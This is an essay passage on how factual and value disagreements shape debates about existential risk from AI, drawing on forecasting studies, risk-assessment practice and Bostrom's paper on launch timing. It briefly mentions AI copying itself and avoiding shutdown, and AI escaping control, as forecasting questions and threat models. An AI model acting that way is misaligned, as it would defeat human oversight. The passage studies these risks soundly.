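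The participants spent eight weeks reading, making forecasts and arguing online and on video calls. At the start, the median worried participant put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 25 percent, and the median sceptic put it at 0.10 percent. By the end, the medians were 20 percent and 0.12 percent, and many participants said the arguments weren't the reason they had changed their forecasts. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap.

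The institute traced much of the gap to four descriptive questions:

- how soon AI will far surpass people in every relevant field;
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction;
- how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone;
- how well society will respond to the danger.

Timing explains more of the disagreement than is apparent from the figures for 2100. Both groups thought it about 90 percent likely that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the sceptics expected this in 2450. The worried group saw a 40 percent chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, and the sceptics saw a 30 percent chance.

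People with different values will find the sceptics' 30 percent more or less alarming. Someone who cares only about people now alive can ignore most of it, because the sceptics spread the danger over many centuries, but someone who thinks a life counts equally whenever it is lived should find it nearly as alarming as the worried group's 40 percent. The participants could therefore agree on the thousand-year forecast and still disagree about how urgent the problem is.

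The institute also reports "fundamental worldview disagreements". The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, which makes the sudden extinction of humanity unlikely. The worried group thought instead about what happened to large mammals on most continents when humans arrived. The two groups therefore disagreed about which part of history is the better guide. They also differed in their epistemic standards, since the worried group was more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. The main reported differences between the two worldviews aren't ethical, which Narayanan and Kapoor's definition of a worldview allows.

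Readers of the institute's summary questioned even the difference over theory. One noted that it would be a general difference in worldview only if the worried group also trusted long arguments on other subjects. Another suggested that the sceptics could simply say that nothing like this had ever happened, while anyone predicting a break with the past has to explain how it would come about. On that view, the worried group relied on theory because of the position they were defending.

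Koçak and colleagues give the project too much weight when they cite it as independent support for their findings. They reason that participants had every opportunity to express unstated values during such long discussions. But none of the four hypotheses in the institute's summary is about ethics, and the participants were trying to explain why their probabilities differed, so they had little reason to discuss how much risk would be worth taking.

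The summary's one hint about values is that many sceptics thought their own forecasts were worryingly high. Their worry makes sense, since a 0.12 percent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 9.6 million expected deaths. It also suggests that their low forecasts didn't come from caring less about extinction.

The project also shows that a factual disagreement can be very hard to settle. The participants looked for questions whose answers, known by 2030, would bring the groups closer together, such as whether evaluators would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. One of the best questions they found would, on average, close only about 5 percent of the gap. The 22 participants were chosen because they disagreed, and they made their forecasts in 2023, so a different group today might find better questions.

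### Assumptions in academic papers

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) looked for unstated assumptions in the academic literature. They searched two databases in September 2024 and got 233 results. After they removed duplicates and papers that weren't mainly about existential risk from AI, 81 peer-reviewed papers remained. At least two of the three researchers read each paper.

The assumptions the reviewers criticise are mostly descriptive. Many of the papers treat AI as a rival that will overtake humans, and a considerable share assume that it may become conscious or acquire a will of its own. Almost none discuss the chips, money and political conditions that AI development depends on. The reviewers also object to the epistemic habit of calculating the probability of distant and complicated events, which they think makes speculation look like science.

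The reviewers find an important value premise, longtermism, in parts of the literature. One paper suggests that humanity might start preparing humanoid robots as its "heirs". Another rejects longtermism as "absurd". The reviewers describe longtermism as the view that possible future people are more valuable than people alive today. That is unfair to most longtermists, who usually claim only that future people matter equally.

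The review is better evidence that these assumptions exist than of how much they matter. The reviewers write "many papers" or "a considerable proportion" instead of giving counts, and they don't test which conclusions would still hold without longtermism. They also left out books and blogs, which make up much of the debate.

They also want policymakers to pay less attention to the worst imaginable outcomes and more to the harm AI is doing now. Part of their reason is descriptive: they think the worst outcomes are implausible. They add that attention to one problem takes attention from another. Their recommendation also depends on a premise about how much present harms matter compared with a small chance of catastrophe. They looked for hidden assumptions behind predictions that AI will escape control, but didn't examine the case for concentrating on present harms in the same way.

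### Surveys and cultural outlook

Values might influence the debate without appearing in anyone's argument. According to the theory of *cultural cognition*, people tend to believe in the dangers that fit their social outlook. Someone who dislikes regulation, for example, may find it easier to doubt a danger that would call for more of it. Dan Kahan and colleagues found that people who knew more science and were better with numbers were more divided along cultural lines over climate change.

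If something similar happens with AI, two people's different values could lead them to different beliefs about cause and effect, which they would then argue about sincerely. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that they studied where arguments conflict, not why people believe them, so their 11.1 percent figure is not an upper limit on how much values shape factual beliefs. But as with the dentist's X-ray, a listener can still check the causal claims, whatever led someone to make them.

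*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), which surveyed AI researchers and the public about AI that could have experiences of its own, gives some evidence that outlook matters. Among the public, more religious people were more likely to support regulating or banning such systems, but among AI researchers, they were more likely to say that governments should encourage them. A person's position therefore can't be predicted from religion alone. The survey's questions were also about machines with feelings rather than extinction.

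People's estimates of the danger can also change in one evening. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a poll of 89 people at a public lecture event at Harvard. Their average estimate of existential risk from AI rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and they agreed more strongly that the risk should be a global priority. Their estimate changed more than the worried group's did in eight weeks of the adversarial collaboration, but they had chosen to attend and already thought the danger was very high, while each side in the collaboration heard from well-prepared opponents. The poll also can't show whether people gave the issue a higher priority because they thought the danger was greater or because the speakers had made them care more about it.

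### Judging the danger and choosing a policy

Values matter more directly in choosing a policy than in estimating a probability, so we should expect studies of people's views on how dangerous AI is to find few conflicts over values.

A difference over whose lives count can outweigh even the wide gap between the median forecasts in the adversarial collaboration. Suppose that a sceptic puts the chance of extinction at 0.12 percent, a worried person puts it at 20 percent, and a pause would halve the danger. If both count only people now alive, the sceptic expects the pause to save 4.8 million lives and the worried person expects it to save 800 million. But if the sceptic also counts the 10¹⁶ people who might live on Earth in the future, she expects it to save six trillion. She then has far more reason to pause than a worried person who counts only the living, even though she thinks extinction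 is 167 times less likely.

Nobody knows how common such sceptics are. The podcast interviews could help, because they include 157 conclusions about regulation and governance. However, the researchers compared opposing arguments only on existential risk, jobs and companionship. Comparing opposing arguments on regulation would better test whether values drive disagreements about policy.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with experience in AI and found two clusters of opinion. People in one saw AI as a tool that its users can control, while people in the other saw it as an agent that might resist control. He also asked a policy question about when the world should build AI that is better than the best human scientists. Answers ranged from "never" to "as fast as possible". Those who said "never" mostly rejected the statement that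 we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, giving it an average of 1.8 on a five-point scale, while those who wanted such AI soon gave it 3.4.

So people's preferred policies correlated with their descriptive beliefs, as one would expect if they disagree about policy because they disagree about the facts. But the same pattern would appear if people who wanted AI soon had convinced themselves that it could be switched off. Only about 10 percent of the people Field contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers in his sample came from a single fellowship programme.

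His survey also suggests that people can worry about AI without thinking the danger is large. Although 43 percent of respondents agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. They may have thought that even an overstated risk deserves some attention, which is partly a judgment about how bad a catastrophe would be.

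The survey contained little else about values. The closest was a statement that some AIs may have "their own welfare that we should care about". Field found that opinions on this statement were only weakly related to people's other beliefs, and says that support was similar across professions. But safety researchers rated it 4.3 out of 5 on average, compared with about 3.3 for academics and 3.2 for people in industry. This difference may be due to chance, because the sample included so few safety researchers. The statement also combines a factual question about whether machines can have welfare with a moral one about whether we should care.

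A more direct test would be to tell all participants to assume the same danger and benefits, then ask who would still want a pause.

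## Ways of separating factual from value premises

If everyone in a study assumed the same danger and the same benefits, most of their remaining disagreement would come from their values. Regulators have spent decades trying to separate facts from values in their own decisions. In the 1970s, American agencies fought over saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde, and critics suspected that officials who wanted to ban a substance would also exaggerate its dangers.

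### Assessing a risk and deciding what to do about it

Congress asked for a study of whether one organisation should estimate such dangers and another should decide how to respond. The committee's answer was the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), which distinguishes two tasks:

- *Risk assessment* uses the evidence to estimate what a hazard does to people's health.
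- *Risk management* weighs the possible responses, taking account of the assessment along with engineering, costs and politics, and chooses one.

Assessors of a chemical ask whether it causes a disease, how the chance of disease changes with the dose, how much people take in, and what this implies for their health. Assessors of an AI model could similarly ask whether it can help someone make a pathogen, how much difference the help makes, how many dangerous people could get it, and how likely an attack would then be. Whether the model's benefits are worth the danger is a separate question.

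The committee wanted agencies to keep the two tasks clearly distinct, but advised against giving them to separate organisations. Separate organisations wouldn't fix the basic problem, which was a lack of data, and would make it harder for regulators to get answers to their questions in time. The committee instead asked agencies to write down every assessment, explain why they had chosen one method over another, and have independent scientists review major assessments.

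These explanations matter because the choice of model can greatly change the answer, as it did for dioxin. In another case, scientists used three mathematical models to estimate what dose of a nitrosamine would give cancer to one rat in a million. The models gave 0.03, 0.04 and 2.7 parts per billion. The last figure makes the chemical look 90 times less dangerous than the first.

When the evidence doesn't show which model is right, an assessor may choose one because it is cautious. The committee called such choices *risk assessment policy*, to distinguish them from the political and economic choices that come later. It admitted that a scientist's choice can be "a mixture of fact, experience (often called intuition), and personal values" that is hard to separate. The scientist may sincerely consider the choice a technical judgment even when a regulator considers it a decision about how cautious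 to be.

The committee wanted agencies to adopt *inference guidelines*, which set out in advance what assessors should do when the evidence leaves a choice open. Without them, an agency could use a cautious model for chemicals it wanted to ban and a lenient one for chemicals it wanted to leave alone. The committee never claimed that assessments would be free of values, and a guideline may still be too cautious or too lenient. But the same guideline applies to every chemical, and people can argue about it before they know whom it will hurt. The evaluators who disagreed about 14 doubtful transcripts could likewise agree on how to classify doubtful cases before reading any transcripts.

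Different decisions can call for different guidelines. The National Research Council thought worst-case assumptions could be appropriate for deciding which chemicals to test next, but less so for deciding how strictly to regulate a chemical. A false alarm wastes a test in the first case but could close a factory in the second. AI developers could likewise use a very sensitive test to decide which models need closer study, without treating every alarm as a reason to cancel a release.

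### Asking the right question

The 1983 approach brings in the decision-makers' values mainly at the end, when they receive the assessors' summary. In 1996, another committee of the Council called this view of the summary "seriously deficient". The report's opening chapter, *The Idea of Risk Characterization*, explains that a summary can be scientifically excellent and still answer a question that doesn't matter much to the people affected.

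The US government had spent billions of dollars studying whether radioactive waste might leak from a proposed underground store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. Opponents raised two questions that a better estimate of the leaks wouldn't answer. They asked why the waste had to be buried permanently now, when the nuclear regulator considered storage on the surface safe for decades to come. They also asked why it should go to a region that had no nuclear power plants and already hosted the country's nuclear test site.

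The committee therefore wanted *analysis*, in which experts use rigorous methods to answer factual questions, to alternate with *deliberation*, in which officials, experts and affected people discuss what matters and what to investigate. In 1989, Florida Power Corporation began looking for a power station site. Its staff and a group of outside environmental advisers told consultants which factors to consider and how much weight to give each. The consultants analysed the possible sites on that basis and reported back. After five rounds, they had ranked the last six sites and picked one. The weights expressed values, and the staff and advisers could revise them after seeing the results.

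Deliberation can also help when people disagree about the facts. In 1992 and 1993, negotiators were trying to limit the harmful by-products of disinfecting drinking water, but they knew too little about the quality of untreated water. They proposed a provisional limit and a rule requiring large suppliers to collect the missing data, and they agreed to reconsider the limit a few years later. People who disagree about how much a pause in AI would help could similarly agree on a short pause, a list of things to find out and a date for reviewing the pause.

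The 1996 committee still distinguished facts from values. It wrote that no amount of analysis can determine whether a 30 percent lifetime risk of cancer for one person is worse than a 15 percent risk for each of two people, although the expected number of cancers is the same.

Repeated deliberation takes time, and AI companies sometimes release new models only months apart. But the National Academies recommended the full process only for unusual or very controversial decisions, and standard procedures for routine ones. A public body could deliberate once about which harms to measure and how much each matters, apply the result to a series of models, and deliberate again when a model posed a new kind of danger.

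### Conclusions that begin with "if"

A writer can leave the value judgment to the reader by stating the conclusion in the form "If you value X, then do Y." A longtermist, who also values future people, could agree that "if only people now alive matter, the world should launch superintelligence soon" follows from a set of forecasts, and still oppose the launch. She and the writer can then check the reasoning without first settling whose lives count.

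Betz suggested this form for scientists whose findings depend on what error rate counts as acceptable. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) is a longer example. It states its person-affecting standard near the start and leaves the impersonal one for later work.

Readers easily forget the condition, though, as some did when they mistook Bostrom's 97 percent for a risk he would accept. Repeating the condition in the sentence that gives the conclusion helps, especially if others are likely to quote that sentence alone.

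A condition can also be too vague to be useful. Nearly everybody cares about human survival, so "If you care about human survival, support a pause" mostly makes opponents look callous. It also leaves out the forecast that the pause would work. A more useful version is "If you would wait a year for new medicines to cut the risk of extinction by half a percentage point, and a one-year pause would cut it by that much, support the pause." This is much clumsier, but readers can see what they would give up and what they would get, and they can reject the value or the forecast separately.

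Authors can still slant the result by choosing which value assumptions to work from. If a dozen papers calculate what follows from caring only about people now alive, readers may come to treat that view as normal. An author can reduce this danger by including at least one conclusion that follows from values she rejects.

### A one-year delay

Comparing the results under several conditions shows whether a dispute depends on facts or values. Suppose developers could launch a superintelligence today or spend a year making it safer first. A failed launch would kill all 8.2 billion people now alive. A successful one would immediately end all deaths, which now number about 170,000 a day according to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. These assumptions are extreme, but they keep the arithmetic short.

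At 170,000 a day, about 62 million people would die during the year's delay. The delay breaks even if it saves as many lives in expectation as it loses, which means that it must cut the risk of extinction by

62 million / 8.2 billion = 0.76 percentage points.

Now hold the facts fixed by assuming that the delay would cut the risk by 0.5 points, and vary the values:

- *Living people count equally, however they die.* The delay saves an expected 41 million lives and loses 62 million, so launching now is better.
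- *Deaths caused by the launch count ten times as much as other deaths.* Someone might hold this view because she thinks killing people is much worse than failing to save them. The 41 million deaths now count as 410 million, so delay is better. It would be better for any cut above 0.076 points.
- *Future generations count too.* With the 10¹⁶ future people of Bostrom's estimate for the Earth alone, the delay saves an expected 50 trillion lives, so it is better by a huge margin.

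If the cut in risk rises to 1 percentage point, the delay saves an expected 82 million living people, more than the 62 million it loses, so the first verdict reverses.

| What counts | Break-even cut in risk | If delay cuts risk by 0.5 points | If delay cuts risk by 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living people, all deaths equal | 0.76 points | Launch now | Delay |
| Living people, deaths caused by launch count tenfold | 0.076 points | Delay | Delay |
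| Living people and 10¹⁶ future people | Less than a millionth of a point | Delay | Delay |

People with these three sets of values disagree if the cut is 0.5 points and agree if it is 1 point, even though their values don't change. If research narrowed the estimate from between 0.2 and 2 points to about 1 point, it would end this dispute without changing anyone's moral views. Narrowing it to about 0.5 points would instead show that the remaining dispute was about values.

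Holding the values fixed and varying the facts shows what evidence each person should look for. Someone who counts living people equally needs to know whether the delay would cut the risk by more or less than 0.76 points. She also needs to know how dangerous a launch would be today, because the simple calculation assumes that everyone who dies during the delay would have survived a launch. If launching today carries a 50 percent risk, half of them would have died anyway, and the break-even cut falls to about 0.38 points, so a cut of 0.5 points justifies the delay. If the risk today is 10 percent, the break-even cut is about 0.69 points, and a cut of 0.5 points is too small to justify waiting.

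Someone who counts 10¹⁶ future people needs to know whether a delay would cut the risk at all, but hardly needs to know by how much. A delay could raise the risk if a less careful developer caught up in the meantime.

We can also swap two people's premises. Suppose Anna expects a cut of 0.5 points and counts all deaths equally, so she wants to launch. Ben expects a cut of 1 point and counts deaths caused by the launch tenfold, so he wants to wait. Anna would want to wait if she adopted either Ben's estimate or his values, but Ben would want to launch only if he adopted both of hers. It would therefore be misleading to attribute their disagreement to the facts alone or to the values alone.

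### What counts as "low" risk

Factual and value premises are harder to separate when a company publishes only a verdict, such as "safe" or "low risk". Readers can't tell what threshold the company used unless the company states it.

Older industries often publish a numerical threshold for acceptable risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is "unacceptable", while one below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable". Someone can accept the engineers' risk estimate for a particular nuclear plant and still think these thresholds are too lax.

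AI companies mostly use *capability thresholds* instead, which are levels of ability at which a company adds safeguards or stops a release. For example, Anthropic protected Claude Opus 4 more strictly because of its threshold for help with weapons. Ziosi and colleagues object that such thresholds are used as a proxy for risk but don't include the likelihood or severity of harm. The thresholds also often leave out circumstances that affect the danger, such as who wants to carry out an attack.

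It can be hard to find the value judgment behind a capability threshold. Suppose a company allows its model to give a beginner a lot of help with virology. It may believe that beginners would still fail for lack of equipment, which is a descriptive premise. Or it may think that some added risk of an attack is worth accepting for the sake of medical research, which is a value premise. The threshold is the same in both cases, so an outsider can't tell which premise to dispute.

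Labels can be equally uninformative. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lets developers describe a risk with a word such as "moderate", a pair of ratings such as "unlikely" and "high impact", or a range of probabilities and losses in euros. Readers can directly compare only the numbers with the level of risk they consider acceptable.

A risk described as low may also be low only by comparison. Many developers report *marginal risk*, the difference in risk between their model and a baseline, which may be human performance, the world at an earlier time, the company's previous model or a competitor's model. Ziosi and colleagues warn that shifting baselines could hide a gradual rise in total risk. If each new model raises the total risk by 10% over the one before, every company can truthfully call its own addition small, but after ten models the risk is about 2.6 times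 what it was.

A company that calls a risk "low" should state the threshold, the period and the baseline. It can't simply borrow the threshold from another industry. If a regulator applied Britain's "broadly acceptable" limit of 1 in a million to the yearly chance of human extinction, acceptable risks would include one with 8,200 expected deaths a year and a chance of losing every future generation.

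Companies also have to decide whether a model is acceptable overall. A new model might make cyberattacks less likely and manipulation more likely. Some industries accept a rise in one risk if others fall at least as much, but applying this rule to AI means judging how many prevented cyberattacks make up for a manipulated election. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies' frameworks usually judge each risk separately and say little about how to combine them.

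The European code separates caution from estimation in one place, where it asks developers to leave a safety margin in case the tests miss something, the model improves after testing or the safeguards fail. The expert who told a minister that a 5 percent danger was 15 percent included his caution in the estimate without saying so. With an explicit margin, he could have reported 5 percent and said how much room for error he recommended, and the minister could have decided whether that was too much. Companies often omit the margin, according to Ziosi and colleagues.

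### Who is entitled to set the threshold

In American aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration decides how often catastrophic accidents may happen, and manufacturers have to meet its standard. AI companies mostly set their own risk thresholds. They have a conflict of interest because they profit from releasing models. Their engineers also have no special authority to decide how much danger other people should accept, however well they understand the models.

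She does know better than most politicians what a given test can show. This suggests dividing the work much as the 1983 committee did. A public body would decide what probability of a given harm is acceptable, developers would work out which test results show that a model meets that standard, and outside evaluators would check the developers' reasoning. A company could still set itself a stricter standard.

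The public body couldn't derive its number from evidence alone. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, discuss a rule that treats a hiring outcome as unfair if any group's selection rate is less than 80 percent of the highest group's rate. The figure comes from legal precedent and tradition, and they know of no evidence that it marks unfairness better than 70 or 90 percent would. Evidence could show how many applicants each figure would affect, but people would still have to decide how much inequality to tolerate. A somewhat arbitrary number can be legitimate if a body with the authority to choose it did so openly and can change it.

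The people at risk should have a say in choosing the threshold for acceptable risk, partly because they might be angry otherwise, but also because the right threshold depends on their circumstances. The Food and Drug Administration had become cautious about drug trials after several promising medicines turned out to have unacceptable side effects. When AIDS spread, activists and doctors persuaded the agency to create faster procedures for certain cases. Without discovering that the drugs were safer than the agency thought, the activists had shown that a threshold meant for other patients was wrong for people who would soon die without treatment.

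Extinction is a risk to everyone. The National Academies give the consent of the governed as one reason for letting affected people take part in decisions, and that reason applies across borders. About one person in 24 lives in the United States, so an American threshold would mostly affect foreigners, who can't vote for the officials setting it. An international body would have a better claim to set the threshold, but governments would first have to create one and agree to obey it. Until they do, a national regulator is a better choice than a company because it answers to at least some of the people at risk.

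No procedure will produce a threshold of acceptable risk that suits everyone. A majority might accept a risk that a minority of healthy young people would refuse, or refuse one that dying patients would gladly take. A vote would settle the law, but it wouldn't show that the losing side had misjudged its own interests.

### Values in the choice of options and outcomes

The main objection to all these methods is that somebody has to decide what to analyse before the analysis starts. *Judgment in the Risk Decision Process*, the second chapter of the National Academies' 1996 report, gives several examples. In one, analysts in the 1970s compared the risks of coal and nuclear power without considering slower growth in the demand for energy. Even if their figures were accurate, they left out an option that many people preferred.

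They can leave out outcomes just as easily. Chester, Pennsylvania, was a city of about 40,000 people, most of them poor and Black, with two oil refineries, a trash incinerator and several other hazardous sites. When a company proposed to add a plant for cleaning contaminated soil, the state offered to calculate how much the plant would add to residents' health risks. Residents objected that the city already had more than its share of pollution, and a low estimate for one more plant wouldn't have answered that objection.

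Even ordinary statistical methods can favour one side. A standard test assumes that an activity has no effect and rejects that assumption only if the data are strong enough. The committee pointed out that this puts the burden of proof on people who want to restrict the activity. If a developer applies such a test correctly and finds "no significant evidence of danger", the finding still depends on the starting assumption that its model is harmless.

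The calculation about a one-year delay is open to the same objection. It counts only deaths, ignoring dictatorship, unemployment and everything else people fear or hope for from AI, and it considers only two options. Suppose there were a third, in which developers spent the year using safer, specialised AI to prevent half of all deaths. The delay would then lose 31 million lives instead of 62 million, and the break-even cut would fall to 0.38 points. With a cut of 0.5 points, adding this option means that someone who counts all living people equally should choose delay instead of launch, even though her values and her estimate of the risk haven't changed.

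This objection is correct, so no expert can provide a purely factual analysis and leave all the values to someone else. Putnam's thesis that facts and values are entangled also supports this conclusion, since even the names of some outcomes, such as "manipulation", contain a judgment. But the objection doesn't make the methods useless, because critics can use them too. Chester's complaints led the regional office of the Environmental Protection Agency to agree to study all the city's pollution together. That study would still be a factual analysis, but it would address a question the residents wanted answered.

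Sometimes a dispute over framing contains an overlooked factual question. When California sprayed pesticide to eradicate the Mediterranean fruit fly, the debate was mostly about whether the spray harmed people. The official analysis assumed that the flies had just arrived on imported fruit. Critics replied that the flies were already breeding in the state, so spraying could not eradicate them and biological pest control deserved consideration. They also suspected that the state preferred its assumption because it reassured buyers of Californian fruit. Entomologists could investigate where the flies were breeding, whatever the state's motives.

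Anyone who dislikes the two options in the example about a year's delay can add a third and quickly redo the arithmetic. They can't do this with the bare claim that a launch would be reckless, because the speaker hasn't said which deaths she counted, what alternatives she considered or how large she thinks the danger is.

Some values don't fit into such calculations. The National Academies describe opponents of adding fluoride to public water who argue that people have a right to choose what they consume. Proof that fluoride is safe and good for teeth wouldn't satisfy them. Someone who thinks that nobody may endanger other people's lives without their consent would object to launching a superintelligence for a similar reason. Giving each death caused by the launch ten times as much weight doesn't represent this view, because a large enough benefit would still outweigh the deaths. An analyst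 should state the view as a separate condition: if it is wrong to impose a risk of extinction on people who haven't agreed to it, developers may not launch without that agreement, whether a year's delay would cut the risk by half a point, by one point or not at all.

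## What honesty about the mixture requires

An analyst can state a condition only if she has noticed it. The residents of Chester and the critics of the fruit-fly spraying both found assumptions that the official analysts had overlooked, so nobody can promise an audience a complete list of the values behind an argument. People can still avoid misleading others about the values they know they are using. They can fail at this in at least four ways:

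- lying about their values;
- leaving out a value premise that the conclusion needs;
- presenting a value judgment as a finding;
- arguing from premises that appeal to the audience while privately relying on others.

### Dishonesty and ordinary persuasion

Suppose a senator asks a campaigner whether her proposed ban on superintelligence should end once someone can build it safely. She hopes the ban will end then, but says no because the senator's voters would hate the idea. She has lied about her values, and it matters because a temporary ban is a different policy from a permanent one. Declining to answer would not have been a lie, though the senator could have drawn his own conclusions.

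Leaving out a value premise is usually harmless. Soares didn't need to explain that people in a car heading for a cliff would rather live. But suppose an executive tells lawmakers that his company should be free to release a model because it would raise the yearly chance of a deadly pandemic by only 1 in 10,000. If the pandemic would kill 10 million people, that is 1,000 expected deaths a year, and his conclusion depends on the premise that the model's benefits are worth those deaths. If he leaves this premise out because he expects the lawmakers to reject it, he is deceiving them, even though everything he says is true. A good test is whether the speaker would mind if someone else stated the missing premise.

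Presenting a value judgment as a finding does harm even when the speaker means well. Someone who announces that "our tests show the model is safe enough to release" gives listeners the impression that experts have settled a question the listeners are entitled to judge for themselves. She may believe what she says, because scientists can sincerely mistake a choice about caution for a technical one, as the National Research Council's 1983 committee noticed. In that case she is careless rather than dishonest, but she loses that excuse if she repeats the claim after someone points out the mistake.

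Choosing premises because they appeal to the audience is mostly ordinary persuasion. A vegetarian who thinks eating meat is wrong may tell her brother that beans are cheaper. If they are, she has given him a good reason, even though it isn't hers. She would be dishonest if she knew beans cost more, or if he asked why she gave up meat and she said it was the price. Someone who worries about AI mainly because of the distant future can likewise talk to parents about the danger to their children, provided she believes it is real and large enough to justify what she is asking for.

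### An expert in front of lawmakers

Kevin Elliott, a philosopher of science, argues in *A Tapestry of Values* (2017) that values can legitimately influence research under certain conditions, one of which is that scientists are open about those values. Other people can then see how the values affected the results and decide whether they would have chosen differently.

Suppose an expert tells a legislative committee that the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 is 8 percent. Where the evidence was ambiguous, she chose the more worrying reading, because she thinks missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm. The less worrying readings would have given 3 percent. The committee plans to restrict AI if the chance is above 5 percent, so its decision depends on a choice it doesn't know she made.

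Elliott's proposal would help the committee only if the disclosure is specific. If she says "I tend to be cautious", the lawmakers learn which way she leaned but not how far. Giving both figures would let them see that the choice matters and make it themselves. She can't explain all of her dozens of smaller choices in a ten-minute statement, so she should start with the ones that could move the figure across the committee's threshold.

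People may trust an expert less if she is open about her values. In 2017, Elliott and several colleagues published two online experiments about a scientist giving an opinion on BPA, a chemical used in some plastics. They found preliminary evidence that the scientist could lose credibility by acknowledging values. The effect varied with whether readers shared the scientist's values and whether the scientist's conclusion went against those values.

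The philosopher Andrew Schroeder thinks openness isn't enough to earn trust. People who learn that a finding depends on values they reject have little reason to rely on it, and most can't redo the analysis with their own values. In *Democratic Values* (2021), he proposes that when scientists can't avoid a value judgment, they should use the values of the public or its representatives instead of their own.

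This suits the expert quite well, because the public's representatives are sitting in front of her and could have told her before she began which kind of mistake they most wanted to avoid. But the committee may be divided. If 12 members want the cautious reading and 8 don't, a figure of 8 percent follows the majority's values and is of little use to the minority, who need to hear the 3 percent as well. Schroeder's proposal also applies only to scientists who serve the public. It wouldn't stop Yudkowsky or Andreessen from arguing from their own values in a book or an essay.

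Stephen John doubts that Rudner's argument applies when scientists address the public, and he also doubts that scientists should always be open with the public. In *Epistemic Trust and the Ethics of Science Communication* (2018), he argues that many people have a false picture of how science works, so they may mistake good practice for misconduct when they see how scientists behave. In 2009, hackers released emails by climate scientists at the University of East Anglia, including one that mentioned a "trick" for presenting data. Scientists use the word for any clever method. Many people took the emails as proof of fraud, but several inquiries found none.

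One of the lawmakers may believe that real scientists never let values affect their work. When the expert explains why she chose the worrying readings, he decides that she made the whole thing up, and he ignores even the 3 percent. Her openness leaves him with a less accurate belief than silence would have. John is right that this can happen, and a duty of openness that ignores it would be naive.

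But his argument is weaker for an AI forecast than for climate science. It assumes that the experts have reached a reliable conclusion that the audience would be better off accepting. Many independent lines of evidence support the view that people are warming the planet, but the AI expert's figure of 8 percent more than doubles when she reads the doubtful evidence differently. A lawmaker who accepted the figure without knowing this would trust it too much. Unlike newspaper readers, he can also ask questions at a hearing.

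She can address much of John's worry by describing the evidence before giving her own view. She could say that the evidence supports anything from 3 to 8 percent, depending on how one reads the doubtful cases, and then explain why she would lean towards the higher figure. This follows Betz's advice to report the whole range, and it lets the committee see where it needs to use its own judgment.

### The dispute over Bostrom's paper

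Bostrom's 2026 paper on when to launch superintelligence counts only people now alive. Critics objected to this assumption, and some also objected to how he presented it. One wrote that a reasonable paper would have put an assumption this important up front. Bostrom asked whether anything could be more up front than the title, which ends with "Mundane Considerations for Existing People". The critic answered that existing people care about the future of humanity, so nobody could tell from the title that the paper leaves that future out.

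The critic is right about the title. In a footnote to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom acknowledges that people may have preferences about future generations. But he says in the second sentence of the abstract that he takes a "person-affecting stance", and he later explains the phrase, contrasts it with an impersonal view and repeats the limit at the start of his conclusions. In another footnote, he mentions his 2003 finding that even very long delays can be best on the impersonal view. A careful reader therefore learns what the assumption is and that a different one can reverse the advice, but a minister's aide who reads only the abstract may not know what "person-affecting" means.

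So Bostrom did state his value premise. Another critic called it dishonest not to say prominently that most people would find the perspective sociopathic. But some people sincerely hold person-affecting views, and honesty doesn't require an author to disparage an assumption he has already stated.

The critics have a better case against particular passages where Bostrom presents a value judgment as a finding. He opens the abstract by comparing superintelligence to risky surgery, before he has mentioned any stance, and in the conclusions he calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without saying for whom. The comparison depends on the stance, because a patient who dies in surgery usually leaves family and friends behind, while a failed launch would leave nobody. He also titled the table containing the 97 percent figure "Acceptable AI-risk", although he later rejected that reading of it.

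Bostrom's introduction lists the long-term survival and flourishing of intelligent life that began on Earth among the benefits of superintelligence. That benefit is largely impersonal, and his model leaves it out, along with the future lives that a failed launch would prevent. The calculations are consistent, but the introduction gives readers an impersonal reason to build superintelligence that he never weighs against the impersonal reason to wait.

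He also never varies how much future people count, so his checks don't show how far the result depends on his stance. He varies the discount rate, the quality of life after a launch and people's dislike of gambling, and reports that such checks don't overturn "the basic result". But the earlier calculation showed that giving up a tenth of our life expectancy for humanity's sake could more than double the wait, so the result is less robust than a reader might suppose.

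Some of the overstatement concerns only facts. Bostrom writes that building superintelligence reasonably soon would raise our life expectancy even on very pessimistic assumptions. But if the risk is 99.5 percent, as Yudkowsky thinks, launching now would give people an average of 7 more years instead of 40. The claim could be true on Yudkowsky's assumptions only if the risk fell before the launch, which he doesn't expect to happen soon. Bostrom says in the paper that it "becomes clear" that our life expectancy would be higher, but in a copy he posted on a discussion forum, he says it becomes "plausible", which is much easier to defend.

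#### How the slogans travelled

One critic predicted that people would quote the surgery comparison and "swift to harbor" without the assumption behind them. Bostrom agreed that this was plausible. He said he wasn't especially good at staying on message, and suspected that trying much harder would remove whatever value his work had.

The early coverage partly matches the prediction. The blog Marginal Revolution introduced *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* by reprinting the abstract, including the sentence about the stance. Exame's Brazilian article *Arriscar a extinção para viver 1.400 anos?* (2026) has a headline saying that for this philosopher the risk is worth it, but the article explains that the argument covers only people who already exist. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026), by a writer who openly favours acceleration, also explains this limit and reports that Beff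 Jezos, a leading promoter of faster AI development, praised Bostrom for endorsing acceleration.

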